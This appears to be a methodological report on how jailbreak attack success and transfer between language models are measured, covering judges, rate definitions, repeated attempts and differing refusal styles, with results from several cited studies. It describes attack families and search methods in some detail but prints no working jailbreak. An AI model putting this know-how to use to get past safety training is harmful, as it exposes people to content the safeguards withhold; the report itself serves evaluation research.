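# Comparing Jailbreak Transfer Across Language Models: How Attack Success Is Judged and Counted

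## What a claim that a jailbreak transfers asserts

A large language model writes by predicting the next piece of text. Companies that offer one as a chat assistant first train it to continue text from a very large body of writing. In later stages, they teach it to follow instructions in a conversation. These stages include safety training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of acceptable answers, or rewards the answers that raters prefer, until it declines to help with things like weapons, fraud or harassment. An answer in which the model declines is called a refusal.

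A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce something it would otherwise refuse to produce. The request is the harmful thing the attacker asks for, and a bare request is one sent to the model without an attack. An attack changes the form of the request. The attacker may set it inside a role play, translate it into a language that is rare in the training data, argue for it with persuasion techniques, work up to it gradually over a long conversation, or append a near-gibberish string that a search algorithm has found to weaken refusals. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts more than thirty published methods into seven types.

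In the same survey's notation, an attack T turns a request P into a jailbreak prompt T(P), the model M returns an answer R = M(T(P)), and a judge takes P and R and returns true or false. The judge is given the original request because the jailbreak prompt may hide what the attacker wanted. A judge can be a person, a rule (for instance, an answer counts as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals), a small trained classifier, or another language model with written grading instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge records a success, given a stated number of attempts.

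An attack transfers when someone finds it on one model and it also works on another. The source model is the one on which the attacker found or tuned the attack. The target model is the one on which the attacker then tries it, and whose answers go to the judge. Transfer matters for security because an attacker can prepare an exploit on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download, and then apply it immediately to a closed commercial system, as *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes. The formal definition in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) includes the original model, the new model, and a success criterion fixed beforehand, such as a safety classifier or human annotation. Many shorter definitions leave out the criterion, although it is needed to determine whether an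 attack "works" on either model.

### What a cell of a transfer table depends on

In this invented example, researchers tune one attack on model A and another on model B, then try both on models C and D with the same 100 requests.

| | Target model C | Target model D |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tuned on source model A | 60% | 20% |
| Attack tuned on source model B | 45% | 30% |

The 60% means that a judge counted C's answers to 60 of the 100 requests as successes. At least five things besides the attack and the model affected that number.

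The requests are a sample, usually a small one. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the common sets hold between 100 and 500 requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150, the 95% interval around the 50% success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Sampling the model's answers adds more noise.

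Researchers may send C the identical text that worked on A (prompt-level transfer) or write a new prompt for C using the same kind of approach (strategy-level transfer). They also calculate transfer rates differently. Xu and colleagues divide by all prompts made on the source model, whereas *SEMA* (2026) divides by only those that had already worked there. The number of attempts also affects the rate, since a request that fails once may succeed on the fiftieth try.

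Changing the judge can change the success rate in a cell more than any of these factors. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B, both from 2023, and the newer Qwen3-8B) with 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways. Averaged over all attacks and models, the success rate was 68.3% when any answer without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, 20.0% under a trained classifier, and 26.8% under a grading model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was.

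Finally, the result depends on how the target words a refusal, how often it complies without any attack, and what safeguards its operator has added. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks tuned on the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, well below the rate on several open-weight targets outside the Qwen family. The suggested reasons are the model's size and differences in alignment, along with safeguards in the deployed service and filters at its gateway, which are not properties of the model itself. The set-up affects the result even for an open-weight model with no operator in between. Beyer and colleagues ran one suffix-search attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, under several reasonable configurations that differed in the chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's), the filter on permitted characters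 and the numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they removed the system message.

### The probability behind the rate

An ASR depends on so many inputs that it is fair to ask what it measures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft researchers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, takes up this question. It uses tools from the social sciences, which have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy or intelligence.

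They begin with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The two percentages are beyond dispute as a description of those patients. The claim that the new treatment is better also covers patients outside the trial, and it assumes that three-year survival is a good measure of "better". If the researchers had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old, the comparison would have been invalid no matter how many patients were in the trial.

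An ASR stands in the same position as the survival rate. It estimates what Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, and three things fix that probability. The success criterion s states which answers count as undesirable behaviour; it returns 1 or 0 for each answer and is the verdict that an ideal expert would give. The goal distribution D says which requests matter and how often each kind occurs. The conditions C cover everything the attacker may use and do, including whether the attack comes from the target itself or from another model. For an attack τ on a target model L, with one answer per request, the probability is

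α = Pr[ s(L(τ(P)), P) = 1 ], for a request P drawn from D.

Nobody can compute α directly, so an experiment replaces D with a finite list of requests and s with a judge J. It reports the ASR, which is the share of requests on the list that J marks as successes.

On this account, two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures its own probability without systematic error. A published comparison on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, fails the first condition. A new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%, but the 89% took the best of 392 sampled answers to each request, while the 31% used one answer per request. The two figures estimate different quantities, so they cannot show which attack is stronger.

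Validity can fail because of the requests or because of the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests on political activities in a list that Chu and colleagues had built from the usage policies of large AI providers. Complying would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in one case, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed, often because the request asked whether the model could do something rather than asking it to do it. A model that politely answers such a question is counted as jailbroken. Judge error is a danger for transfer studies when it varies with the target model, because a judge that misclassifies C's answers more often than D's will produce a gap between two equally vulnerable models.

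A criterion can also be precise without being sensible. One could define undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example to separate disputes about whether a measurement is accurate from disputes about whether the thing measured has anything to do with safety.

Identical procedures therefore do not guarantee that two cells are comparable. Researchers can send the same text to C and D, use the same judge with the same settings, and still get a distorted gap if the judge handles the two models' styles differently. Different procedures can also give comparable results. A study of toxic speech in Canada, for example, needs different instruments for English and French, but its results are comparable as long as both instruments use the same definition. Similarly, a transfer study might have good reason to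 use a different judge for each target, provided it checked each judge against the same human standard.

Beyer and colleagues criticize current evaluations but also set out the case in their defense. Small samples take few resources and can show that a new attack works if the effect is large, and machine learning has progressed in other areas despite flawed metrics. The point about sample size holds for random noise, but adding requests does not reduce systematic error, which can be larger than most of the effects that jailbreak papers report.

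### Three claims that one table can carry

People use a table like the one above to support three claims: that an attack works on both target models, that one attack transfers better than another, and that one target model is more exposed than the other. The same distortion may invalidate one of these claims without affecting another.

The least demanding claim is that the attack tuned on A works on both C and D. It is close to what Chouldechova and colleagues call an existence proof, the traditional use of red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), which requires examples but no rates. A person can check it by reading a few answers from each model, and it makes little difference whether the true rate on D is 20% or 30%. The claim can still be wrong for two reasons. First, the judge may record successes where there are none, and every further attempt gives it another chance to err.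 In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, an attack in which the target model rephrases the request over several rounds reached 98% on Vicuna and 100% on Qwen3 when the absence of refusal phrases counted as success, but 64% and 4% when a grading model judged the answers. The attack therefore works on both models according to the first judge but hardly works on Qwen3 according to the second. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated either judge for this setting, so the figures alone do not show which was wrong. The second reason is baseline compliance. If D would have answered the bare request anyway, there was no refusal to overcome and nothing has transferred.

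The claim that A's attack transfers better than B's requires success rates that are comparable between the attacks. In the invented table, A's attack is ahead on C and behind on D, with an average lead of 2.5 points. Baseline compliance matters little here, since both attacks face the same targets with the same requests, and subtracting the same baseline from both leaves the gap unchanged. Unequal numbers of attempts distort the comparison a great deal, and so does a judge biased toward one style of attack. Among the eight attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested, translation into rare languages came first under the refusal-phrase rule, with 96.0%, and last under the grading model, with 2.7%. When they read the 50 final answers that a separate scorer had picked from Vicuna's output, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The sample is small and they claim no statistical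 significance, but a gap of 93 points does not come from sampling noise. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million answers and found that the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks.

"Better" is also ambiguous. In the transfer tests of Xu and colleagues, the attack with the highest average success rate on the target models, 43%, was on average a little under half as successful there as on its source models. Another attack averaged only 11% on the targets, but that was higher than its average on the sources. The first attack ranks higher by danger to the target, and the second ranks higher by how much of its success carries over.

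The claim that C is more exposed than D is the hardest to support, because any other difference between the two models can affect the comparison. The judge may misread one model's refusal style, the models may differ in baseline compliance, or only one operator may run a filter. A less obvious factor is resemblance to the source model. Angell and colleagues tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models and compared how the models represent ordinary prompts internally. Among the 380 ordered pairs, the more similar two models' representations were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. A target may therefore look exposed because it resembles the source, and the order could change with a different source. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Vicuna had the highest overall rate under all three judges,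 but they decline to say why because the three models differ in design, training and generation settings.

The choice of attacks also affects how models rank, even when each attack is run afresh against each model. Xu and colleagues ranked ten models from 2024 and early 2025 by their average ASR over 13 attacks. They write that o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest average, about 17%, but their table gives 16.8% for o1-mini and 23.2% for Claude, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 23.6%. Claude and Gemini had similar averages but were vulnerable to different attacks. One attack, which rewrites the request and nests it in a harmless-looking task, succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude and 27% on Gemini. Another, which mutates ready-made templates, succeeded 1% of the time on Claude and 64% on Gemini. Without the template attack, Claude's average rises to 25.0% and Gemini's falls to 20.2%, which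 reverses their order.

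## The same prompt or the same strategy, and how many attempts

Xu and colleagues ranked their ten models by running every attack from scratch against each one. Because they carried nothing over between models, the ranking shows how exposed each model is to a set of methods, but it is not evidence of transfer. Other comparisons place such figures next to figures for attacks that did move between models, and call both attack success rates.

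### What moves from the source to the target

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a jailbreak method as a procedure that takes a model to work on, a set of requests and a judge. It returns a set of transformations, each of which turns a request into an attack prompt. An attacker who then moves to another model has four options, ranging from reusing all of these transformations to reusing none.

In prompt-level transfer, the attacker takes a finished prompt x, found for a request P on source model A, and sends it unchanged to target model B.

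The attacker may instead reuse a template, a rule τ that turns any request into an attack prompt, for example by inserting the request into fixed text. The attacker finds τ using a set of requests on model A, then sends τ(P′) to model B, where P′ is a request not used in the search. Both the model and the request change. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the literature uses "transfer" for either change, so a template described as "transferable" may have been tested only on new requests to the original model.

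A third option is to keep only the strategy. A person or an attacker model (a language model that writes the attacks) receives a description of the approach and writes a new text for B. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, by Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), the attacker model writes prompts from a string of plain-language instructions. After each round, two other models revise the string according to which prompts came closest to working on the source. The string is a strategy and could be given to an attacker model that faces a new target. But the researchers sent the finished prompts to other targets, so their transfer results are prompt-level.

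Finally, the attacker may run the same search method from scratch on B, using nothing found on A. If the method succeeds on both models, it is general, but no jailbreak has transferred.

If the prompts sent to B would have been the same with a different source model, the source contributed nothing and there was no transfer. This test separates this last case from the others.

*JailBound* tested one search both ways, which shows how much the success rates can differ. The search starts from attack prompts written by a fine-tuned model and adjusts them using a model whose internals the attacker can access. In one experiment, the researchers tuned the prompts separately on each open-weight target. In another, they started from the same prompts but tuned them only once, on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and sent the resulting text to the other targets. The "High-Value" version of the search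 looks for prompts that push the model steadily toward answering. The "Safety-Sensitivity" version looks for prompts where a small change would alter the model's behavior most. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target model | Before tuning | High-Value, tuned on the target | High-Value, tuned on Qwen2.5-14B | Safety-Sensitivity, tuned on the target | Safety-Sensitivity, tuned on Qwen2.5-14B |
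|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4 | 61.2 | 34.1 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7 | 60.4 | 36.3 | 45.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 57.8 | 31.5 | 43.4 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 24.1 | 50.1 | 35.7 | 34.9 | 53.1 |
| Yi-6B | 33.8 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 50.6 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4 | 71.6 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 68.5 |

For the High-Value version, running the search afresh on the target gave rates 14 to 27 points higher than replaying the text tuned on Qwen, so treating the fresh-search figures as evidence of transfer would badly overstate it. For the Safety-Sensitivity version, the replayed text did better than text tuned on the target itself on all six targets, by 18 points on Mistral, so a fresh search doesn't set an upper limit on transfer either. The researchers have no tested explanation for this. Each setting uses 169 prompts, so a single rate near 50% has a margin of about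 7.5 points either way. The gaps on Llama and Gemma could therefore be noise, but those on Mistral, Yi and Qwen3.5 are less likely to be.

The prompts in the "before tuning" column are already attacks, and they are the same for every target. Llama-3.1-8B answered 21.4% of them before any tuning. Tuning on Qwen raised the High-Value rate to 34.1%, so it added about 13 points. The other 21.4 points do not depend on the source model.

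### Borderline cases

Identical text can reach two models as different input. Each model's tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the chat template around those tokens differs between model families. In *JailBound*, the replayed prompt necessarily goes through the target's own tokenizer and template, so B receives a different token sequence from the one A received. This probably matters little for an attack written in ordinary sentences. It matters more for a near-gibberish string that an algorithm tuned token by token, because the target's tokenizer may split the string into different tokens.

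An attack can lose effectiveness before it is tried on another model. *JailBound* tunes the numerical vectors that represent words inside the source model, and the tuned vectors need not correspond to real words. To produce text it can send to other models, it replaces each vector with the nearest entry in the source model's vocabulary. Across six comparisons on the source model, this conversion cut the average success rate from 37.1% to 30.3%. In one recorded case, a judge scored the answer to the tuned vectors 0.850 on a scale of unsafety from 0 to 1, and the answer to the converted text 0.000. A low transfer rate can therefore come partly from the conversion rather than the target's resistance, so the fair baseline is the converted text's success rate on the source model.

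The system message is also part of the input, and removing it changed the success rate of a suffix attack on Llama-3.1-8B by tens of percentage points in experiments by Beyer and colleagues. It is sensible to count a replay as prompt-level transfer when everything the attacker controls is identical, and to report the tokenizer, template and system message as test conditions, since an attacker on a commercial service cannot choose them.

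Attacks that run over several turns are harder to classify, because in many of them the attacker writes each turn in response to the model's last reply. *SEMA*, which trains a model to write multi-turn attacks, compared its attacks with several older multi-turn methods. The researchers ran each older method against one model, extracted the attacker's turns, and replayed them to the other models. The attacker's words stay the same, but the new target gives its own replies, so a fourth message that presupposes the third reply may no longer make sense. A failure may therefore show only that the script no longer fit the conversation. *SEMA*'s own attacks avoid this problem because the trained attacker writes all its turns in advance.

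The same comparison has a more serious problem. *SEMA* reports transfer from Qwen2.5-3B, a 2024 model, to GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from 2025. For most of the older conversational methods, however, the attacker first conversed with GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers then replayed the attacker's turns to Qwen, kept those that succeeded, and sent them to GPT-4.1-mini again. Qwen is labelled the source, but it only filtered the prompts. This report defines the source as the model on which the attack was developed, so for these prompts the source and the target are both GPT-4.1-mini. *SEMA* discloses this arrangement and describes it as a disadvantage for its own method, which still scored higher. The column therefore cannot show how well the older methods transfer.

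*SEMA*'s trained attacker is a borderline case. It learned by attacking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and writes a new text for every request, so it carries over a strategy, stored in its parameters, rather than a fixed prompt. Under the judge used for AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, its first attempts succeeded on 77.2% of the requests with Llama, 79.9% with Qwen2.5-3B and 83.3% with GPT-4.1-mini. The success rate was therefore no lower on the two models it had not practiced on. This is good evidence that the strategy carries over, with two qualifications. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers during training, so one of the targets helped shape the attacker. The training set also included 80% of the AdvBench requests, so for most of them only the model was new.

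Feedback from the target makes strategy-level transfer even harder to identify. Suppose an attacker model receives a strategy that worked on A, writes a prompt for B, reads B's refusal, and rewrites the prompt. After one round, most of the prompt may still come from the strategy, but after fifty the attacker has in effect run a search on B and might have found the same prompt without the strategy. No specific number of rounds marks the boundary, but a control experiment can measure how much the strategy contributed by giving the same attacker model the same number of queries to B without the strategy and comparing the results. A study without this control should at least report how many queries the target received before the successful one.

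### Which prompts to divide by

Even with the unit settled, researchers can calculate a rate from the results in several ways. Suppose they tune one prompt on source model A for each of 100 requests, then replay all 100 prompts on target model B. Forty prompts succeed on A, and 20 of those also succeed on B. Of the 60 that fail on A, 12 succeed on B.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| All successes on B, divided by all prompts (32 of 100) | 32% |
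| Successes on both, divided by successes on A (20 of 40) | 50% |
| Successes on both, divided by all prompts (20 of 100) | 20% |
| Successes on B, divided by successes on A (32 against 40) | 80% |

All four figures are correct, and people could call any of them the transfer rate. *JailBound* uses the first, the unconditional rate, which counts every prompt tuned on the source, whether or not it worked there. *SEMA* uses the second, the conditional rate, because an attacker can use a small open model as a free filter and send only the prompts that work on it to an expensive closed model. The conditional rate is the share of those prompts the attacker can expect to succeed, but it leaves out the 12 prompts that would have worked but were filtered out.

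The conditional rate is higher here because success on A and success on B tend to fall on the same prompts. Exactly how much higher follows from a short calculation. If X is 1 when a prompt succeeds on A and 0 otherwise, and Y is the same for B, then

conditional rate − unconditional rate = Cov(X, Y) / (success rate on A).

In the example, the covariance is 0.20 − 0.40 × 0.32 = 0.072. Dividing it by 0.40 gives 0.18, the gap between the conditional rate of 50% and the unconditional rate of 32%. The two rates are equal if there is no association between the two models, and the conditional rate is lower if the association is negative.

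Success on the source and success on the target may be associated for reasons unrelated to the attack. Some requests are milder than others, and both models answer those readily. A weak attack succeeds on the source only with the mild requests, which are then likely to succeed on the target as well. Filtering on source success therefore selects easy requests and gives the weak attack a high conditional rate.

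*SEMA*'s AdvBench results appear to show this effect. Jigsaw Puzzle, an attack that splits the request into fragments spread over several turns, succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini for 58.7% of all requests. Chain of Attack, which plans a conversation and then revises it, succeeded for 13.1%. The order reversed among prompts that had already worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where Jigsaw Puzzle scored 55.5% and Chain of Attack 60.3%. These percentages correspond to about 119 surviving prompts for Jigsaw Puzzle and 58 for Chain of Attack, out of 520 each. Chain of Attack also built its prompts in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, which may have helped it, so easy requests probably don't fully explain the reversal.

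When an attack rarely works on the source model, its conditional rate is calculated from very few prompts. FlipAttack, which reverses the text of the request, has a conditional rate of 33.3% from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1-mini on AdvBench, more than three times the 10.0% of ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes. But FlipAttack succeeded on Llama for only six prompts (1.2% of the requests), and two of those six also succeeded on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM's rate is based on about 330 prompts. On the other request set that *SEMA* used, 159 requests from the public collection HarmBench, FlipAttack had no successes on Qwen, so the conditional rate would be zero divided by zero and the cells are blank.

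Even when the models don't differ, the conditional rate should also fall below 100% if answers vary from one try to the next, because some prompts succeed on the source by luck. If each of the 100 prompts has a 40% chance of working on A every time, about 40 succeed at first, and only about 16 of those succeed when sent to A again. The conditional rate from A to itself is then 40%, so a transfer rate of 40% from A to B would mean that no success was lost by switching models. *SEMA* let its target models vary their answers in the ordinary way and averaged over repeated experiments. Averaging steadies the figure but does not remove this effect, which comes from choosing prompts by a single success. *JailBound* had its models always take the most probable next word, so a prompt's result on the source is nearly fixed. The remedy is to rerun the successful prompts on the source and report how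 many succeed again, which takes little compute.

The unconditional rate is the natural choice for comparing how much two attacks endanger a target, because it covers the same requests for both attacks. Measuring how much of an attack's success carries over from the source to the target requires the conditional rate and the repeat rate on the source. Researchers can avoid the choice by publishing the four counts (worked on both models, on A only, on B only, on neither), so that readers can compute any of these figures.

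### One answer or the best of many

So far each prompt has had one try. An attacker may try a request many times, and researchers usually count the request as a success if any try works. The success rate at k attempts is the share of requests with at least one success in k tries. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the name "attack success rate" obscures this, since the figure is the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved, not the share of attacks that worked.

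If a single try works with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k works is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. The number 392 comes from a comparison on Llama 2 in which generation exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its inventors tried 49 settings and drew eight answers from each, for 392 in total. A scoring model picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the judge ruled on that one. GCG searches for a suffix over 500 steps, and the researchers drew a single answer using the suffix from the last step. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a fairer test that takes 392 of the 500 suffixes produced during the search and gives GCG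 credit if any of them works. The published figures don't show which method would score higher on that test.

They then repeated part of the study on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, with the original 100 requests, to see where the high rate came from. They drew 49 answers per request at each of the 49 settings. The rate for a single answer stayed near 20% across the settings, except at the highest temperatures. (Temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable word.) The best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings became more random. The original study presented some settings as making the model more vulnerable, but they mostly don't raise the success rate of a single answer.

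Two hypothetical models show how the average success rate can stay flat while the best-of-49 rate climbs. Model C always answers the same 20 of 100 requests and always refuses the other 80. Model D has a 20% chance of answering each request. With one attempt per request, both score 20%. With ten, C still scores 20%, while D scores 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. Raising the temperature made Llama 2 less like C and more like D. The success probability fell for many requests that had been easy, and rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for many that had been hard.

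The example also shows why the average success rate at one attempt is not enough to calculate the rate at k attempts. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k holds for a single request, but applied to the average over requests it gives too high a figure whenever they differ in difficulty, because it is concave in p. *SEMA* measured success at several values of k, so its results allow a check. The rates below are percentages for HarmBench requests, judged by HarmBench's own classifier. Augmentation is an attack that randomly changes the request's text at every attempt, and Jailbreak-R1 is a model trained to write varied single-message attacks.

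| Attack | GPT-4.1-mini: 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | Llama-3.1-8B: 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 27.9 | 48.0 | 58.4 | 70.0 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Augmentation | 14.2 | 45.5 | 68.0 | 5.3 | 33.4 | 68.1 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 19.6 | 70.5 | 93.5 | 10.0 | 45.9 | 76.4 |
| *SEMA* | 79.8 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, the formula predicts a 96% success rate after ten tries, but the measured rate is 48%. Its attempts evidently keep succeeding on the same requests and failing on the rest. For Augmentation, the formula predicts 78%, but the measured rate is 45.5%.

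The number of tries affects all three kinds of claim that people draw from a transfer table. Among the four attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM ranks second with one try and last with fifty. Under Augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini looks nearly three times as vulnerable as Llama with one try, but there is almost no difference with fifty (68.0% and 68.1%). The gap between ADV-LLM and *SEMA* on Llama is too small to interpret at any number of tries, since both start at about 70% and approach 100%. None of these rankings is the true one, because the relevant number of tries depends on the attacker. The first column applies to an attacker who risks losing an account after a few refusals, and the third to one who can keep running a script. It is a mistake to compare a figure from one column with a figure from another.

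Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how repeated tries affect transfer. For each of 50 HarmBench requests, they ran their search on a source model for up to 15 rounds of 16 prompts, or 240 prompts in all. In what they call one-shot transfer, they sent the target only the prompt that had done best on the source. In multi-shot transfer, they sent all the collected prompts and counted the request as a success if any worked. The table gives the rates with Llama-2-7B as the source, next to those for PAIR, an older method in which an attacker model converses with the target and revises its prompt after each reply. All the targets date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current models.

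| Target model | One-shot transfer | Multi-shot transfer | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50% | 96% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| o1-preview | 10% | 6% | 16% |

On GPT-4o, the new method does much worse than PAIR by the one-shot rate and much better by the multi-shot rate. Both rates are valid, but they measure different things. The one-shot rate measures how well success on the source predicts success on the target, using a single query. The multi-shot rate measures how likely it is that a large set of prompts made elsewhere contains at least one that works on the target, and finding that prompt requires the target's own answers. The 94% multi-shot rate is therefore almost no guide to how well a typical prompt works. It represents 47 successful requests, which could come from as few as 47 working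 prompts among up to 12,000, or 0.4% of prompts. PAIR's rate doesn't measure transfer, because PAIR develops its prompts in response to the target's replies.

In the o1-preview row, the rate fell from 10% with the single best prompt to 6% with all 240 prompts, or from five requests to three. This should be impossible if the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, because the 240 prompts should include the best one. The drop is probably due to chance. Sabbaghi and colleagues could not set o1-preview's temperature to zero, and they found that the content filters on o1-preview and Gemini sometimes blocked a prompt and sometimes let the same prompt through. For these two targets, they therefore repeated a blocked query three times before accepting a refusal. This was reasonable, but it gave attacks on these targets extra tries that attacks on the others did not get, and the rates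 do not reveal the difference.

Averaging over prompt variants can also hide extra attempts, since an attacker would try the variants one after another. *JailBound* reports 20.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is the mean of 16.1% for its High-Value prompts and 25.5% for its Safety-Sensitivity prompts. Someone who sent both prompts for each request would succeed at least 25.5% of the time, and up to 41.6% if the two never worked on the same request. The mean is the expected success rate of one prompt picked at random, while counting a success whenever either prompt works measures what the pair can do. Both measures are legitimate, but studies that choose differently will report different rates for the same target.

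The maximum success rate over a set of templates can be computed in two ways. Suppose a researcher has 20 templates, each of which works on 15 of 100 requests. The best single template has a success rate of 15%. If a request instead counts as a success when any of the 20 templates works on it, and the successes are independent, the rate is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%. This second rate is never lower than the first. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first "best" and the second "top", and they show that two well-known studies both wrote "Top-1", one for each meaning.

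The "best" figure is also biased upward if the researcher picks the winning template on the same requests used to compute the reported rate. If 20 templates each have a true success rate of 15%, the highest rate measured on 100 requests will average about 22%. A transfer test avoids this bias if the researcher picks the template on the source model and then measures it on the target with new requests. The bias returns if the researcher tries all 20 templates on the target and reports the highest rate.

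Reports of a transfer rate should state how many queries the target received per request and what each further try was: a new answer to the same text, a new text, or a repeat after a block. They should count queries to the source separately, since the operator of the target never sees them. The no-attack control should get the same number of tries, because with more tries the judge's false alarms accumulate and even bare requests start to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. Readers can rarely correct for this, because converting one rate into another requires the verdict on every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments on Llama 2 because the logged data was not detailed enough.

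## Refusals that look different from model to model

Whether an attack gets one attempt or fifty, measuring its success rate requires a judge that can tell when the target model has refused. Models phrase refusals differently, and some responses withhold the answer without an explicit refusal, so a judge may recognize one model's refusals more reliably than another's.

### Forms of refusal

A refusal is a response that withholds what the user asked for, whether the model or the software around it made that decision. A bare refusal declines in a sentence and gives no reason. A reasoned refusal gives one, such as a missing ability, the operator's rules or the harm that could follow. A moralizing refusal condemns the request or the person making it. A redirecting refusal offers or provides a safer alternative. One response often does several of these things.

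Other refusals are harder to see. A model that reasons privately before answering can decide against a request in that hidden text, then show the user something vague without declining. The user may also receive an empty answer. Some operators run a filter, a separate program that checks incoming requests or outgoing answers. If it blocks the exchange, the user sees only an error.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies refusals in three layers, using pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. The first layer records whether a response complies fully, partially or not at all. Coders judge this by what the response delivers, because a model may say it refuses and then answer anyway. For responses that do not comply, the second layer records the stated reason, which may be a lack of ability, the model's own rules, or something wrong with the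 request itself, such as harm or illegality. A bare refusal is coded as giving no reason. The third layer describes the wording. An explicit refusal contains a phrase that directly negates the requested action, such as "I can't help with that", while an implicit one leaves the reader to infer the refusal. Either kind may also include any of eleven other features, such as an apology, a condemnation of the request or a safer alternative.

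Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests, unmodified, to 12 models. Of these requests, 132 came from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and 68 from logs of real conversations. Four of the models ran both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 16 systems and 3,200 responses. GPT-5.5 labeled the responses. On 100 responses that two of the researchers had labeled by hand, its labels matched theirs on compliance in 95 cases and on the reason for refusal in 72 of the 77 refusals.

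The systems complied with 21% of the requests (17% fully, 4% partially) and declined 77%. Filters blocked most of the rest. Compliance ranged from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, to 38% for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Refusal style differed greatly between models. The table gives the percentage of each model's refusals with each feature, without reasoning mode.

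| Model | No reason given | Apologizes | Implicit | Condemns the request | Supplies an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92 | 94 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 61 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 82 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 5 | 91 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 14 | 31 | 84 | 59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18 | 61 | 22 | 72 | 45 |

Refusal style has also changed over time. The OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. Each individual model's style is stable, though. When Li and colleagues collected new responses from 13 of the systems, on a partly different set of 262 requests, the frequency of each feature moved by 3.4 percentage points on average. Repeating an experiment therefore won't average out the errors of a judge that misreads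 a model's style.

A model's refusal style also does not indicate how readily it refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied three older open-weight models. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, they computed the direction in a model's internal activations that separates prompts it should decline from harmless ones. Pushing the activations along any of these directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model declined.

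### Matching refusal phrases

The oldest automatic judge for jailbreaks checks only the wording of a response. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes a typical version. A program converts each response to lower case and searches it for refusal phrases from a list drawn up by the researchers, in this case 30 of them. The response counts as a refusal if it contains any of these phrases and as a successful jailbreak if it contains none. Helm and colleagues add two checks, so that error messages from the provider and responses shorter than ten characters also count as refusals.

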